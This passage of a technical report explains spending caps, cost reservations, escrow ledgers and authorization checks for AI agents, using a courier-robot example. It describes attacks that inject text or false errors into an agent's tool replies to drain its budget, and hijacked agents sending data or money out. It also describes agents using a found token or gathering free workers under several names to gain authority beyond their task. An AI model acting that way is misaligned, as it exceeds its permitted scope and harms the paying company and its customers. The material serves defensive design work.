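when the alert arrives. Suppose an agent has a $100 budget, spends $40 an hour, and the data are eight hours late. It reaches $100 after two and a half hours. The alert arrives eight hours later, after ten and a half hours, when the agent has spent $420. If the message comes at two in the morning and an engineer reads it at eight, the total is $660.

A lower threshold helps only if the agent spends slowly. An alert set at $50 would arrive after the agent had spent $370, and one set at $1 would arrive after it had spent $321. With an eight-hour delay, an alert can arrive before the agent has spent $100 only if the agent spends less than $12.50 an hour. The delay may be longer than eight hours, since AWS says only that it updates billing data "at least once per day".

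Hard caps that rely on late data have the same weakness, because they block new charges based on an old total. Google therefore enforces most of its caps using quick estimates at list prices, before discounts. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, caps set in Google's AI Studio still have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess. At $40 an hour, ten minutes adds $6.67. The same article mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, the delay would add $100.

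### Reserving the highest possible cost

A gateway can avoid waiting for the bill by making a reservation, an amount set aside before an action so that no other action can spend it. Before each call to a model, the gateway reserves the most that the call could cost. When the provider reports the real cost, the gateway deducts it from the budget and releases the rest. This step is called settlement. A new call may start only if

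*S* + *P* + *q* ≤ *B*

where *S* is the cost of all settled calls, *P* is the sum of the reservations for calls still in progress, *q* is the reservation for the new call and *B* is the cap.

Suppose the cap is $10, each call costs $0.50, and the gateway reserves $2 for each. If the agent makes one call at a time, it has spent $8.00 after 16 calls, so the seventeenth just fits and brings the total to $8.50. The next call would need $10.50, so the gateway refuses it and $1.50 remains unspent. If the agent makes several calls at once, five of them reserve the whole $10, and a sixth has to wait until some of them settle.

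The total cannot exceed the cap if no call costs more than its reservation and the gateway checks the budget and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, the gateway could reserve the same money for two calls.

Checking the total before a call is weaker than reserving the call's cost in advance. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that checks a developer's spending before each request but adds the request's cost only after the response. Suppose a developer with a $10 cap has spent $9.90 and starts ten calls at once, each costing $0.50. All ten may pass the check, bringing the total to $14.90. Anthropic describes its amounts as estimates, "a circuit breaker rather than an invoice". Its group caps apply to each member separately, so a $500 cap for a group of 100 people allows them to spend $50,000 in total.

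### When the estimate is too low

To reserve enough, the gateway must know the length of the model's output in advance. It can usually ask the provider to stop after a set number of tokens. Reasoning models complicate this by producing a long internal text before the answer. Customers pay for this text but may not see it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reports that it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the usual limit on output tokens does not reliably cover it.

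In the earlier example, suppose each $0.50 call consists of $0.30 for input and $0.20 for the answer. The agent has spent $8.00 when it sends a difficult question. The model produces 25 times as much hidden text as visible text, which adds $5.00, so the call costs $5.50. The gateway had reserved only $2 for the call, and the total is now $13.50. Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning length as the main protection and reservations to limit the total across calls.

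A reservation can also fail at settlement if the provider reports less use than it bills for. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each degree of underreporting. With accurate reports, no session exceeded the cap. When the reports showed half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the average excess was 13.9%. When they showed a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 137.9%. In a matching run that compared reported costs with the true bill after every three calls, 593 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 22.9%. Khan also cites four real fault reports about missing or wrong usage data. A cancelled response can also leave costs undercounted if the final usage figure never arrives.

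### Khan's 63 overruns

Khan also compiled a catalog of past overruns from fault reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Khan selected agent projects that at least 1,000 users had bookmarked and that either offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan searched these projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110, which came from 21 projects and dated from 2023 to 2026.

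| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed overruns | 63 |
| Gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged | 28 |
| Requests for a missing budget feature | 14 |
| Borderline cases | 5 |

Most of the losses were small, and the largest was about $2,150 for a single user. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In one project, a component that monitored the agent used up to two million tokens in a single call.

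A second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's choices, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their labels were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. The count of 63 comes from a different grouping, so the high agreement supports it only indirectly. Khan also sorted the entries by cause, and the largest group was 27 cases of agents repeating failed steps. Agreement on causes was only 0.44, so Khan treats that classification as exploratory.

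The catalog shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but not how often they happen, because Khan chose projects and reports that already showed signs of trouble and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without any. It also omits closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found possible cases in 12. Only one rater assessed that sample, and the result counts projects, not runs. Khan adds that in no catalogued case did anything prevent the overrun before a user had paid, but the catalog would miss most overruns that a cap prevented, because people rarely file fault reports about them.

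### What caution costs

Khan built a small software library that reserves money before each call and tested it against five existing tools. Three limited the number of steps an agent could take, and two tracked costs but checked them only after a call. With a cap of two cents, all five overspent in each of 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. In a related test, a tool that counted steps let an agent spend about 14 times its cap. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimator did as well as Khan's library, so the benefit there came from reserving money before each call.

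The amount a reservation ties up depends on the estimator. The last column applies Khan's figures to the earlier $10 cap and $0.50 calls.

| Estimator | Reservation compared with real cost | Added delay per call | Where sequential calls stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: counts bytes and adds a safety margin | 2.51 times (median), 6.20 times (mean) | Negligible | $9.00 at the median, $7.00 at the mean |
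| Adaptive: adjusts the margin | 2.11 times (median) | Negligible | $9.00 |
| Direct: has the tokens counted first | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds | $9.50 at 1.1 times |

A cautious estimator leaves little of the budget unused when an agent makes one call at a time, because only the last reservation goes unspent. It leaves more unused when the budget is small or many calls run at once. In Khan's trial with an existing agent framework and a five-cent cap, the fixed estimator let 22 of 40 tasks run and refused 18, with almost a fifth of the money unspent. Khan also calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would set aside about $3,000 a day to spend $500, which matters if it has to pay in advance.

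### Three agents and one counter

In eleven of the catalog's entries, one agent hands work to several others. Khan reproduced the typical error with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the budget, made a model call that cost 23 units, and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so each found the full 60 units available, and together they spent 69.

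Khan compared this with three disciplined designs, one of them at two budget sizes:

| Design | Budget | Agents allowed to call | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no coordination | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three parts, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
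| The same split with a larger budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check the counter and reserve units from it. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so 60 units could not cover two reservations. Splitting 60 units equally among the three agents gave each 20, too few for any call, while splitting 100 gave each about 33, enough for one.

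The two locks worked only because the programmer remembered to write them. In the split design, the Rust programming language makes the mistake harder to make because its compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it. This protection covers only one running program, so budgets shared across machines that can fail need further safeguards. It is of little use to most agent developers for now, since none of the 21 projects uses Rust. The thirty runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they show how the error works but not how common it is.

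### Overruns that an attacker provokes

Some overruns are deliberate. An attacker may want to run up a competitor's bill or exhaust its budget. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, study three ways of doing this through the tools an agent uses:

1. The attacker plants useless text in a tool's reply. The agent's software sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each call, so the customer pays for the same text repeatedly. If the text has 5,000 tokens and the agent makes 20 more calls, it adds 100,000 tokens.
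2. The attacker makes a single reply enormous.
3. The attacker sends false error messages, and the agent keeps trying again.

The defense uses a trusted program to control the agent's budget. The program divides the task into steps in advance and gives each step a one-time budget based on what similar steps needed in normal runs. Restarting or renaming a step does not add to its budget. A gateway reserves part of that budget before every model call. Before the next step can begin, the program must confirm in the company's records that the previous one is complete, for example that a customer's order has changed.

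The gateway stops a step if it runs out of money or the agent gets stuck in a loop. The program may then allow a limited number of recovery attempts, paid for from a separate pool that nothing can refill. Without such a pool, an attacker could gain a fresh budget by causing repeated failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the defense on simulated work such as airline and retail customer service. The comparison agent had the same list of steps but no budgets. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and each attack at its strongest, the results were:

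| Attack | Tokens without the defense | Tokens with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down from 57% to 43% |
| One enormous reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 percentage points |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up from 43% to 48% |

Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens and completed 76% of the tasks, so the defense barely affected normal use. It worked very well against enormous replies but saved only 5% against false errors. Because the comparison agent had no spending limit, the test doesn't show how much of the saving an ordinary hard cap would have achieved. Chen and colleagues also used fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the defense might do better. The defense works only for tasks that a company can divide into steps beforehand and check against its records.

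Across all strengths of attack, the agent completed 55 to 64% of its tasks with the recovery pool, compared with 21 to 31% without it. A budget that simply stops the agent may save money but leave most of its tasks unfinished.

### When the cap does the harm

OpenAI warns that its hard limits "can interrupt production traffic", meaning requests from services that customers are using. If the courier company has a monthly cap on the model that plans its robots' routes, and a faulty loop exhausts it on November 9, every robot loses its route planning until December 1 unless someone raises or removes the limit. Some of the delayed parcels may contain medicine. An attacker who can make the agents waste tokens could cause such an outage on purpose.

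Whether a cap is worth this risk depends on how fast someone can react. If a runaway agent wastes $40 an hour and an engineer can stop it within two hours, the company loses $80 without a cap. An outage that costs $500 an hour would be far worse. But this assumes a prompt alert. If the data are eight hours late, the agent runs for ten hours and the loss without a cap is $400. It could be thousands of dollars if the agent spends faster.

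The company can reduce the conflict by setting different limits for different work. OpenAI and Google both allow caps for individual projects, so the company could set a low cap for experiments and a high one for route planning. It could also use shorter periods, such as the daily caps that Anthropic's gateway offers. An exhausted daily cap would block the robots until midnight at the latest, rather than for three weeks.

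Responding in stages as spending approaches a limit gives a person time to decide what to do. A ready-made AWS setup sends an email at 80% of the budget and, at 90%, takes an action the customer has already chosen. Anthropic's programming agent warns developers at 75% and 95% of their spending cap. These warnings help only if the spending total is up to date, and an AWS alert set for 80% may arrive long after the customer has passed 100%.

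A cap should also stop as little as possible. Before Google introduced its caps, a customer who wanted a cutoff could disconnect a project from its payment account, but that could shut down everything in the project. Google Cloud says the new caps pause requests but leave the customer's resources intact. Firebase, Google's service for app developers, advises developers to write apps that can handle refused requests. Robot 17, for example, might follow a stored map when the route planner stops responding.

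The company must also decide what happens when the budget counter fails. By default, Anthropic's gateway lets requests through if it can't reach its spending records within two seconds, but a customer can set it to refuse them instead. The default keeps a database fault from stopping everyone's work, while the stricter setting prevents uncounted spending. A company could reasonably use the default for route planning and the stricter setting for an agent that runs unattended overnight.

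The courier company could also use a recovery pool. It might let robot 17 spend €1.80 of its €2 daily server allowance on ordinary work and keep €0.20 that only its shutdown routine can spend. When the ordinary money runs out, the robot can still plan a way off the road, return the parcel to the depot and close the server it rented.

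## Dividing a budget among several agents

Suppose the courier company gives one daily budget to a dispatch agent, a program that assigns deliveries to the robots and passes on the permissions they need, instead of giving robot 17 its own allowances. The agent can let robots 12 and 17 read the delivery list, using attenuation if they need only part of it. Any number of robots can hold copies of this permission because reading the list doesn't use it up. Spending, however, does use up the budget. If the last €1.20 will pay for one bridge crossing and both robots have permission to spend it, neither permission is too broad by itself, but together the robots can spend €2.40.

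Checking that each permission is narrower than the one it came from therefore doesn't protect a budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of AIP, an identity protocol for agents. An AIP token can carry a dollar ceiling that agents can lower but not raise when they pass the token on. The ceiling applies to each token separately, so, as with copied tokens, another system has to keep the running total across tokens.

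### Adding up the children's budgets

The most direct remedy is to check the sum. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a contract that limits an agent's tokens, tool calls, time and money and sets conditions for success and for stopping. They cite a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. An agent with a contract (the parent) may issue contracts to other agents (its children) as long as

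*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

where *B* is the parent's budget for a resource and each *b* is one child's share. The rule applies again at the next level, so a child with 30,000 tokens can give its own helpers no more than 30,000 in total.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% of the budget as a reserve and dividing the rest among the agents equally, by estimated difficulty, or by request. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three agents, an equal division gives each agent 30,000. If the first agent finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 are added to the reserve, which then has 22,000 for any agent that needs more.

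They tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, an orchestrating program divided up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, which worked in turn. The three budgets never added up to more than the total, but this doesn't show that total use stayed within the limit, because an agent could exceed its budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the three budgets had added up to exactly 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the total would have been 116,000.

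The overrun occurs because the monitor cannot measure a call's usage until the call ends, a limit that Ye and Tan acknowledge. The monitor can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one from using too much. When agents take turns, the orchestrator can cut the later agents' budgets to make up for an overrun. When agents run at the same time, the orchestrator needs reservations like those in Khan's library.

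The largest reduction in token use came from an experiment in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of 70 problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. But the contract also cut the permitted rounds of revision from six to three and let the agents see how much of their budget was left. Average use was so far below the 50,000-token budget that the limit itself probably prevented little use. Two further experiments tested single agents, so they provide no evidence about how to divide a budget.

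### Ceilings that fall at every step

A budget in tokens or euros does not limit the other damage a helper can do. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes six ceilings, which a trusted gateway sets at the start of a task and tracks as agents pass the work on.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Example for the dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may pass the task on | To a robot, then to one helper |
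| Blast radius | The total damage score of the resources in use | 1.0 |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Two payments |
| Sensitivity class | How confidential the data may be | Addresses, but no medical details |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining work from separate areas | No mixing of customer records and payments |
| Compute cost | Spending on computing | €2 |

A resource's damage score runs from 0 to 1. The default weights are 40% for how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% for how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% for how sensitive the data are. In Muruaga's examples, an entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14 and a production database scores 0.88.

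The gateway also narrows each agent's scope, which here consists of resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. The new agent gets only what both the agent above it and its own role allow, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. If the dispatch agent hands a task to a payment helper, the result might look like this:

| | Dispatch agent | Payment helper's role | What the helper gets |
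|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Toll account, delivery list | Toll account, cloud account | Toll account |
| Actions | Read, pay, send messages | Read, pay | Read, pay |
| Data | Public, customer | Public | Public |
| Forbidden combinations | Reading files and sending messages outside | Paying and changing account details | Both |

The helper's role includes the cloud account, but the dispatch agent has no access to that account and so cannot pass it on.

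Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach within its remaining blast radius never exceed those of the agent above it. A cautious default also multiplies the blast-radius ceiling by 0.7 at each step, so a ceiling of 1.0 falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. However, the proof covers only a single chain from parent to child. The rules keep each child's ceiling no higher than its parent's, but they don't limit the sum of the children's ceilings. Two robots under the same dispatch agent could each have a ceiling of 0.7 and reach 1.4 together, unless the gateway counts both against one total. A company whose agents work side by side would therefore also need Ye and Tan's sum rule.

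The evidence for the chain rules comes from 99 synthetic scenarios with two to eight steps. The software correctly allowed the 23 legitimate cases and refused the other 76. Muruaga also simulated hijacked agents by inserting an attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step. In four simulated workplaces, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the defense and never with it. The defense also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions. The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another set of tests, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0 to 39.9%.

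### How two payments become three

A correct division of the budget can still fail later if a reply is lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator is allowed to authorize two payments and gives one to each of two workers. Here the workers are robots 12 and 17, and the €2.40 budget covers two bridge crossings.

1. The dispatch agent gives each robot €1.20.
2. Robot 12 pays and crosses the bridge.
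3. Robot 17 sends its payment to the bridge operator, but the connection drops before a reply arrives.
4. The dispatch agent waits a minute, assumes that the payment failed and returns robot 17's €1.20 to the budget.
5. It gives this €1.20 to robot 12, which pays for its return trip.
6. The operator's system, which had received robot 17's payment, finishes processing it.

The operator has now collected €3.60, although the budget was €2.40. The robots' shares never totaled more than the price of two crossings, and each robot spent only money that the dispatch agent had assigned to it.

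Waiting longer would not solve the problem, because however long the dispatch agent goes without a reply, it can't tell whether the payment never arrived or went through and only the reply got lost. A refund is right only if the payment never arrived. One-time payment numbers don't help either, because these are three different payments. The operator might agree to refund the third toll, but the robots would still have exceeded their budget, and many purchases are harder to reverse than a toll.

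### Escrow

The remedy is to treat money as spent until someone establishes that it wasn't. Banks have long set aside part of an account balance for a particular purpose, and in 1986 O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, adapted the practice to databases. The aim was to let many users change the same number, such as the stock of a product, without locking one another out while their orders were unfinished. In a slightly simplified version of O'Neil's example, a warehouse starts with 100 units:

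| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 sets aside 20 and requires that at least 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| A customer arranges to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Order 1 goes through | 30 | 80 |
| The buyer cancels order 2 | 50 | 80 |
| The 30 returned units arrive | 80 | 80 |

The database checks each new order against the lowest possible stock. Order 2 originally requested 50 units and required that 20 remain. The database rejected this because nothing would have been left if both orders had gone through. When order 1 later requested 20 more units, the database rejected that too, because it could have left only 10 units and broken the guarantee to order 2.

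O'Neil credits Gawlick and Reuter with earlier methods for handling such heavily used numbers. The new method added a way to keep amounts set aside through long transactions and computer crashes. O'Neil gives the example of a company closing a deal on several continents when a hurricane or a revolution cuts off one of the sites. An escrow officer has set aside the money for the deal, so the company can keep using the rest of its account. The officer returns the money only when it is clear that no other party, acting in good faith, has gone through with the deal. Robot 17's toll payment is in the same position, but the dispatch agent returned the money after a minute.

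### Six places for every euro

Zhu and Wang extend escrow to budgets that pass from agent to agent. In their ledger, each part of the issued budget is always in exactly one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

An agent can spend only available money. Money in transit has left one agent's ledger but has not yet reached another's. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that the agent has prepared but not released. Just before the payment goes out, the money moves to quarantine and stays there while the result is uncertain. It becomes committed when an authenticated receipt confirms the charge. If nobody can find out what happened, an administrator can declare the money forfeited, after which no agent can ever spend it.

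With this ledger, the example goes differently. The numbers count crossings, and every row adds up to two.

| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues the budget | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dispatch agent sends each robot its share | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robots accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
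| Robot 12 pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 17 prepares its payment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 17 sends it, and the reply gets lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A minute passes, and robot 12 asks for another crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 17's receipt arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The timeout changes nothing in the ledger. The dispatch agent has no money to give robot 12, so the third payment never happens. If robot 17 had reserved €2 because it didn't know the exact toll, the receipt would have committed €1.20 and made the other €0.80 available again.

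Robot 12 could get its second crossing only if robot 17's payment had really failed. The gateway in front of the operator's payment system would first have to block that payment permanently, then certify that the payment had never been accepted. The block alone is not enough, because a payment accepted just before it may still go through. If the gateway never responds, an administrator can declare the money forfeited, which leaves one crossing committed and one forfeited. A receipt that arrives after that goes on record but releases no money.

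Keeping reserved and quarantined money apart matters after a crash. If robot 17's computer fails while the money is still reserved, its own records prove that the payment never went out, so the robot can reclaim the €1.20 without asking anyone. If the computer fails just after the money moves to quarantine, the records no longer prove this, so the money stays blocked until the gateway answers, even if the robot never sent the payment. Zhu and Wang accept this loss because paying first and updating the ledger afterwards could leave a real payment with no money set aside for it.

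The ledger also prevents double counting when agents recombine their work. Suppose two agents each report to a third that €3 remains. If both mean the same €3, adding the reports gives a budget of €6 when only €3 exists. The third agent may combine the two amounts only if the ledger shows that they are separate money, and it must remove both from the old accounts in the same step. Zhu and Wang built a deliberately faulty version that accepted outdated records and skipped the check for overlap, and it turned four units of budget into eight.

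### Agents that cannot reach each other

Robots lose their connections in tunnels and basements. Suppose robots 12 and 17 both have a record that one crossing remains in a shared balance, and then neither can reach the other or the dispatch agent. If the company wants its robots to keep working, each must be able to pay when it reaches a bridge. Neither can tell whether the other is also at a bridge, so if both arrive, both pay. When the connection returns, each may report a balance of zero, so the combined ledger looks correct even though the robots have paid for one crossing too many.

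Zhu and Wang prove that, under any protocol, if either of two isolated agents must be able to spend the same unassigned money, then in some cases both will spend it. More reliable computers would not change that, nor would letting the agents decide at random. Either the agents must stop spending from the shared balance while they are isolated, or someone must divide it beforehand.

Dividing the budget in advance is safe but can leave money with agents that don't need it. Suppose the company splits €12 equally among four robots. Robot 17 has four crossings to make that day, and the others have one each. All seven crossings would cost only €8.40, but robot 17 has to stop after two because its €3 share won't cover a third. Half of the €12 remains unspent. Khan's three agents were worse off, since an equal split left none of them with enough for a single call.

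The dispatch agent can reduce the waste by moving unused money between robots while they are connected. Zhu and Wang also suggest dividing the budget by expected demand, rebalancing before a known disconnection and keeping small emergency reserves in several places. If the connection drops during a transfer, the money stays in transit, and the sender can take it back only after confirming that the recipient has not accepted it and no longer can.

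A hijacked robot can't spend another robot's share, but it can exploit this caution to freeze its own share by starting many payments and leaving their results uncertain. The company can limit this by capping how much each robot may have in reserve or quarantine at once.

### Assumptions and tests

The proofs rest on nine assumptions. Some concern the ledger, such as that nobody can forge a grant and that the company issues each grant only once. The following five would be hardest to meet with ordinary payment services and company systems:

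| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the gateway | Robot 17 finds a company card number and pays outside the ledger |
| The gateway recognizes repeated payments and refuses blocked ones | Robot 17's old payment goes through after robot 12 has spent the money |
| The gateway can prevent a charge above the reserved amount | A robot reserves €2 and the operator charges €5 |
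| Receipts and certificates of non-payment are complete and true | The operator certifies that no payment happened, then collects it |
| The ledger records each change completely or not at all | A crash leaves the same €1.20 in two places |

The first assumption fails easily, as the agent that found a Railway token on its user's machine showed. The third often fails for AI models, because hidden reasoning can cost more than the gateway reserved. Even if all nine assumptions hold, the equation applies to each grant separately, so a company that mistakenly issues two €10 grants for the same €10 can lose €20 while both ledgers balance.

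Zhu and Wang wrote the main proofs by hand and used software to check small versions of the system. In one version, with two agents and two units of budget, the software found no violation in any of the 16,592 possible states. They also ran ten scenarios on a local database with two programs, one for the agent's ledger and one for the gateway. They forcibly stopped a program nine times at critical moments, and the budget limit held in all ten scenarios. When they deliberately introduced an error by adding a refund after a timeout, their checking program caught it.

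These tests used no AI model, real payment provider or long-distance network. The database version left out transfers between separate ledgers and the merging of budgets, which Zhu and Wang checked only in the small models. Muruaga's proofs have not been checked by computer, and the work includes no data from a system in regular use. Ye and Tan used commercial AI models but did not test lost replies or broken connections.

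The courier company could adopt part of the method without the bridge operator's help. If the operator issues receipts but can't certify that a payment never happened, the company can still keep uncertain payments charged, though some of the money may stay blocked for good. For tolls this would cost little. If one payment in 200 had no clear result and the fleet made 400 crossings a day, the company would block €2.40 a day. For a €5,000 server contract, it would be worth choosing a provider that can certify when a payment never happened.

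## When an acquired resource brings new authority

Robot 17's €0.90 server was within the robot's spending limit, but it came with a key that also gave access to the customers' addresses. Anything an agent acquires may bring new authority, meaning that the agent can take actions it could not take before. In their paper on runtime authorization, Zhu and Wang argue that existing checks cover the order, the payment and the delivery, but not activation, the decision to let the agent use what has arrived.

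### Three acquisitions that pass every payment check

Their argument rests on three cases, which an earlier section mentioned briefly:

| Case | What the task allows | What the payment records show | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | One isolated server that can only read data, for up to $20 | A correct order, payment and receipt | An administrator's credential and access to outside networks |
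| Free workers | One active worker | No spending | Four workers, enrolled under four names |
| Refund | One working credential | One purchase, one refund, one more purchase | Two working credentials |

In the server case, the provider may deliver exactly what the agent ordered, and the problem may be a default setting that the order didn't mention. On Google Cloud, for example, a new virtual server gets a standard account unless the customer chooses another, according to Datadog's *GCP Compute Engine Default Service Account has overly permissive access to resources*. Depending on the organization's policy, that account can create and delete resources in most of the project's Google Cloud services. Tenable's *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account* recommends against using it, because an attacker who breaks into one server could otherwise reach the whole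 project. An agent that orders a server and doesn't choose an account could get the same access.

A lower spending limit would not stop the agent from acquiring the four free workers, since they cost nothing. Each sign-up also looks acceptable by itself, because each name has only one worker. The violation becomes visible only when someone recognizes that the same agent controls all four names.

The refund case gets worse with repetition. Suppose a credential costs €5 and the agent has a budget of €5. It buys one, gets a refund, and buys another. If refunded credentials keep working, then after ten refunds and an eleventh purchase the agent has eleven working credentials for a net €5.

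### Identical records, different servers

Suppose robot 17 rents the same €0.90 server on Monday and on Tuesday. The key it gets on Monday opens only the server. That night someone changes a default in the company's cloud account, so the key it gets on Tuesday also opens the address storage. The records of the two purchases list the same caller, service, price, permission, mandate, product name and kind of receipt, and differ only in their dates and order numbers.

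Because that record is the same on both days, any rule that uses it alone to decide whether the robot may use the server must give the same answer on both. Allowing the server exposes the addresses on Tuesday, and refusing it blocks a harmless server on Monday. Zhu and Wang conclude that no rule of this kind can accept every permitted resource and refuse every forbidden one. Someone has to inspect the resource after delivery, or the provider has to guarantee in advance a limit on what the resource will be able to do.

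The proof is short and depends almost entirely on its premise that the two records are identical. A seller could sign a receipt that lists the key's actual rights, and the records would then differ. Zhu and Wang accept this and define an experimental delivery statement of this kind, which AP2 does not include among its signed receipts. The argument therefore shows that a record would need to state the key's actual rights, which more signatures on the price and product name would not provide.

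### Launching a server and attaching a role

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, already makes part of this distinction by separating permission to launch a server from permission to attach a role to it. A role is a set of rights within the customer's account. *Granting Permission to Launch EC2 Instances with IAM Roles (PassRole Permission)* explains that AWS obtains temporary credentials for the attached role and makes them available to programs on the server. If permission to launch a server included permission to attach any role, a junior developer could launch one with an administrator's role and use that role's credentials.

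AWS therefore requires a separate permission called PassRole, which specifies the roles a user may attach. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes a similar case, in which a developer creates a small program that runs on demand. AWS refuses the request unless the developer has permission both to create the program and to pass the role specified in the request.

The courier company could let robot 17 launch servers but give them only one role, "route-planning", which gives access to a folder of maps. A request for the same €0.90 server with the role "address-admin" would fail. If the key had come from a role, this limit would have kept the addresses from being exposed.

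The protection depends on how carefully someone writes the permission. AWS warns against a wildcard that covers every role, because it could give users rights that nobody intended. Partial wildcards carry some of the same risk. The example policy in AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* covers every role whose name begins with "DevTeam". If a colleague later creates a role called "DevTeamAdmin", everyone with that policy can attach it.

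A role can also change after launch. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, the change reaches every server that has the role. If an administrator gave the "route-planning" role access to the address storage at noon, a server that robot 17 rented at eleven would also get that access, even though the check at launch was correct.

PassRole also applies only to roles in the customer's own AWS account. It does not cover an access key from another company or a free worker on another website, or limit what several servers can do together. Google Cloud has a comparable permission for attaching accounts to servers. Zhu and Wang want to keep such controls and use their results as evidence in a check that works across providers.

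### Why nobody can check every future in advance

Before the robot leaves the depot, the courier company might prefer to work out everything it could obtain through any series of purchases. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever access file X requires the same kind of forecast. A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can answer such questions for every system.

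Their model starts with an access matrix, like the earlier table of robots and resources. The rows are subjects (users or programs) and the columns are objects. A system also has a fixed set of commands that change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, makes one or more changes. It can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. One of their examples lets a file's owner share it:

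if *own* is in (owner, file), enter *read* into (friend, file)

A starting matrix is safe for a right if no series of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Under this narrow definition, an owner who can share a file makes the matrix unsafe, even if the owner would never share it with the wrong person. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

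The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no program can predict, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
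2. The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. When the machine moves onto unused tape, the command creates a new subject.
5. The right that represents the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

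No program can decide safety for every matrix and set of commands, because such a program could also predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The result does not mean that nobody can prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues say it should not "dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because they can study individual systems or restricted kinds. The same period produced several results about restricted models:

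| Restriction | Can a program decide safety? | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, not in every case | Nothing |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but no fast method is known for all such systems | No command can create a file and give someone rights to it |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably only in exponential time | No new accounts, servers or workers |
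| The specific system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size | The system must follow their particular rules |

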